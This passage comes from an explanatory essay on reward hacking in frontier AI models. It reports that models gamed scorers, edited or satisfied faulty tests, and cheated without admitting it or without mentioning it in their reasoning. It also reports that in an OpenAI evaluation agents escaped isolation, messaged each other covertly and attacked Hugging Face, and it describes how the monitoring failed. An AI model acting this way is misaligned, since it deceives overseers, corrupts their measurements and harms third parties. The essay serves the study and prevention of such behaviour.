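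After o3 had planned one of these hacks, METR asked it ten times whether the plan was in line with the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered yes, so it did not hack knowingly in every case. METR added different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling the model to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to hack in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, the model hacked in 14 of 20 runs, although the scenario was contrived and the model may have recognised that. People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

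The boat in CoastRunners had no way to learn what a race was for, but o3 could describe what its user wanted and still do something else. Ignorance therefore can't be the common factor. In both cases the wrong behaviour scored higher, which supports the claim of shared causes. However, METR notes that its tests gave o3 no reward, so the hacking is evidence of what the model learned in training, where similar tasks were rewarded.

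METR thought most of the cheating it found in 2025 was fairly harmless because o3 openly described what it was doing and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways. It is less clear how much cheating METR missed. It compared two detection methods on a set of runs by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Inspecting unusually high scores revealed three hacks, and using a language model as a monitor revealed four. Both methods caught two of these hacks, making five in total.

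Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. The estimate here is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6 hacks, which would mean that METR missed only one. But the formula assumes that the two methods miss hacks independently. Both probably find blatant hacks more easily than subtle ones, in which case the true number would be higher. The counts are also very small, so the estimate is imprecise.

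METR advised developers who find an exploit to fix the scoring instead of punishing the model, since training a model to satisfy a monitor can teach it to evade the monitor. METR added that if blatant hacking disappeared, developers would need to look harder to make sure they had solved the problem.

### Three measurements of one model

A year later, gaming had become common enough to make one of the main measurements of AI progress unreliable. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how METR treated the cheating.

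| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The gap is so wide because a time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50 per cent. A model given ten tasks that would each take a person 50 hours might solve three honestly, fail two and cheat on five. Counting the cheats as failures gives a success rate of 30 per cent and a horizon below 50 hours, while counting them as successes gives 80 per cent and a horizon above 50 hours. If METR discards them, the model has three successes in five, or 60 per cent, which also puts its horizon above 50 hours but leaves very little data.

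None of the three treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate its ability. METR did not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

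METR was somewhat reassured that the models cheated so openly. It reasoned that if OpenAI could catch these tendencies, OpenAI would probably also catch worse ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR credited OpenAI with monitoring its internal use of models, being willing to share incidents, and choosing not to train against the models' written reasoning. METR also went further than its 2025 warning, saying that much better behaviour in future models could make it more worried. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

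In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a broader comparison, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. It found that every model it had tested on cybersecurity tasks sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. AISI regards its figures as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts.

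AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. This is encouraging because developers can change how they train their models. It also means that the rate of cheating is a poor warning of danger, since a more capable model can do more harm while cheating equally often.

Some of AISI's other results are less reassuring than METR's. Models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, though they were not necessarily hiding it. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, decides how much reasoning to write, and it rarely wrote any for the actions in question. Still, anyone who relies on a model's written reasoning to catch cheating will miss cases like these.

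### The attack on Hugging Face

AISI also described a test that it had set up incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. One model was so persistent in trying to cheat that it tried to get into AISI's own systems from outside, which set off a security alert but caused no damage. In the same month as AISI's post, a similar but far larger incident at OpenAI harmed another company.

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and around 5 per cent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety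 organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had found the answers another way, but after reading a paper about the test, they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. They therefore looked for ways to make their work appear legitimate, and hoped that data held by Hugging Face would help. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

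OpenAI describes the motive differently, saying that the agents sought to cheat by finding solutions online. The motive affects what kind of gaming this was. An agent that steals an answer is taking a shortcut through the task, while one that studies the scorer is targeting the system that produces its score, which is closer to wireheading. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and their account explains why agents that already had answers kept going. But they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the material, and they acknowledge that it made errors and tended to adopt the agents' point of view.

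Both accounts describe agents whose behaviour depended on what they believed about their grader. Ngo and colleagues had this kind of reasoning in mind, though the agents did not behave as their argument predicts for later models. OpenAI says that the agents reasoned very explicitly about deceiving the scorer, and that there was little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. The agents tried to fool the grader, but a person who looked could find most of the evidence.

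OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, but that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join in when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. Similarly, in the CoastRunners example, a longer episode made the same loophole worth more.

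OpenAI describes all this as an instance of a "long-standing problem" and links to its own post about the boat race. It says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, by contrast, argues that hacking is no longer a set of localised bugs, because models can now reason about how people evaluate them. These positions are compatible, since the boat and the agents can share a cause without posing the same danger. The boat could not leave its game, whereas the agents got into another company's computers while searching for points. Patching also works only on hacks someone has observed, and OpenAI discovered many of these in hindsight.

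Unlike the boat, the attack seems to meet the 2016 definition of an accident, because it did harm that OpenAI neither intended nor expected. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also separates accidents from security, and the attack fits that separation less well because the agents were adversaries to Hugging Face.

### Warnings that came early

The months before the attack are the best available evidence on whether such problems are noticed early, and that evidence is mixed. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, a team at OpenAI saw models reaching the open internet from their test environment in late May, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

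In early July, heavy activity by agents caused an outage in an internal OpenAI service, and the security team investigated. The company paused a number of evaluations, worked on the weakness that had given agents administrator access, and replaced the service with a fresh copy, which also erased the messages agents had left there. It approved new experiments on 7 July, and by the evening of 8 July agents were communicating through the service again. Replacing the service had not removed the tendency that made new agents look for such a channel.

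The milder behaviour therefore appeared before the dangerous behaviour, consistent with the claim that problems would be visible early, and people saw some of it. But the expected correction did not happen. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI did not find evidence of its own agents' involvement until 20 July.

Other signs were visible only in records that nobody examined in time. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, which hid a sharp rise in the more serious kind, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to. Pan and colleagues had found sudden shifts when they compared agents of different sizes, but this change happened within a single training run.

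This makes METR's reassurance of June 2026 look weaker. The reassurance rested partly on OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its internal use of models, but OpenAI later explained that this monitoring had concentrated on coding work rather than research workloads such as ExploitGym. Although the agents were as open about their cheating as METR had said such models were, that openness helps only if someone reads what they write.

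### Signs that the problem is tractable

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to training and evaluation. It says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, it found that giving models the instructions and software from its commercial products reduced their tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

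OpenAI calculated these figures after the fact, knowing what to look for, and no outside group has confirmed them. A hundredfold reduction is large, but it would still leave seven of the 700 agents that joined the attack. Those seven might never have found each other, or one might have been enough to start the message board, as one agent did in July.

OpenAI's planned measures include trip wires and stronger isolation, both of which correspond to remedies in the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". This is modest evidence that the remedies are transferable, since engineers still consider them worth using on systems far more capable than the paper's example of a cleaning robot. However, OpenAI's earlier attempt at isolation failed, and the new version has yet to face a comparable test.

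Training may be able to promote good behaviour as well as limit reward hacking. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models at OpenAI on realistic scenarios that rewarded beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of tests of good behaviour, including in areas outside the training, and the gains survived adversarial pressure meant to undo them. It seems that good habits, like bad ones, can spread beyond the area in which they were learned. However, a model may recognise such tests, which makes the results less reliable. OpenAI says that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

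In the newest experiment, from October 2026, Ozer and Nti found very large differences between models. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with a specification and five tests. One test contradicted the specification, so a correct program could not pass all five. They told the agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that a task would be accepted once all its tests passed. They counted an agent as cheating if it edited the tests or wrote a program that satisfied the faulty one.

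Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 120 attempts each. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 per cent of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 per cent. Ozer and Nti had earlier asked GPT-5.6 Sol about similar dilemmas, and it had never chosen the shortcut. Warning the agents that a human auditor would review every file change had no statistically significant effect after correction.

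When Ozer and Nti added a sentence stating that the specification took priority over the tests, all seven models they then tried stopped cheating, in all 280 attempts. By contrast, o3 went on hacking after METR told it not to. One explanation is that Ozer and Nti's original instructions conflicted, so some of what they counted as cheating may have been a guess about which instruction mattered more. That would not excuse the three models that cheated for often failing to tell the user about the conflict. They recognised it in their reasoning 95 per cent of the time, but clearly told the user about it in only 27 per cent of cases.

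Ozer and Nti added the extra sentence after the main experiment and describe the result as exploratory. Their tasks were also small, with a contradiction that a single rule could settle, whereas the designers of a large training run can't write a rule for a conflict they haven't noticed. The two Claude models are better evidence that developers can reduce gaming, since they behaved well without the extra sentence. They could not have hidden any cheating, because the researchers ran each finished program against the original tests. However, the experiment could not rule out that the models recognised they were being tested.
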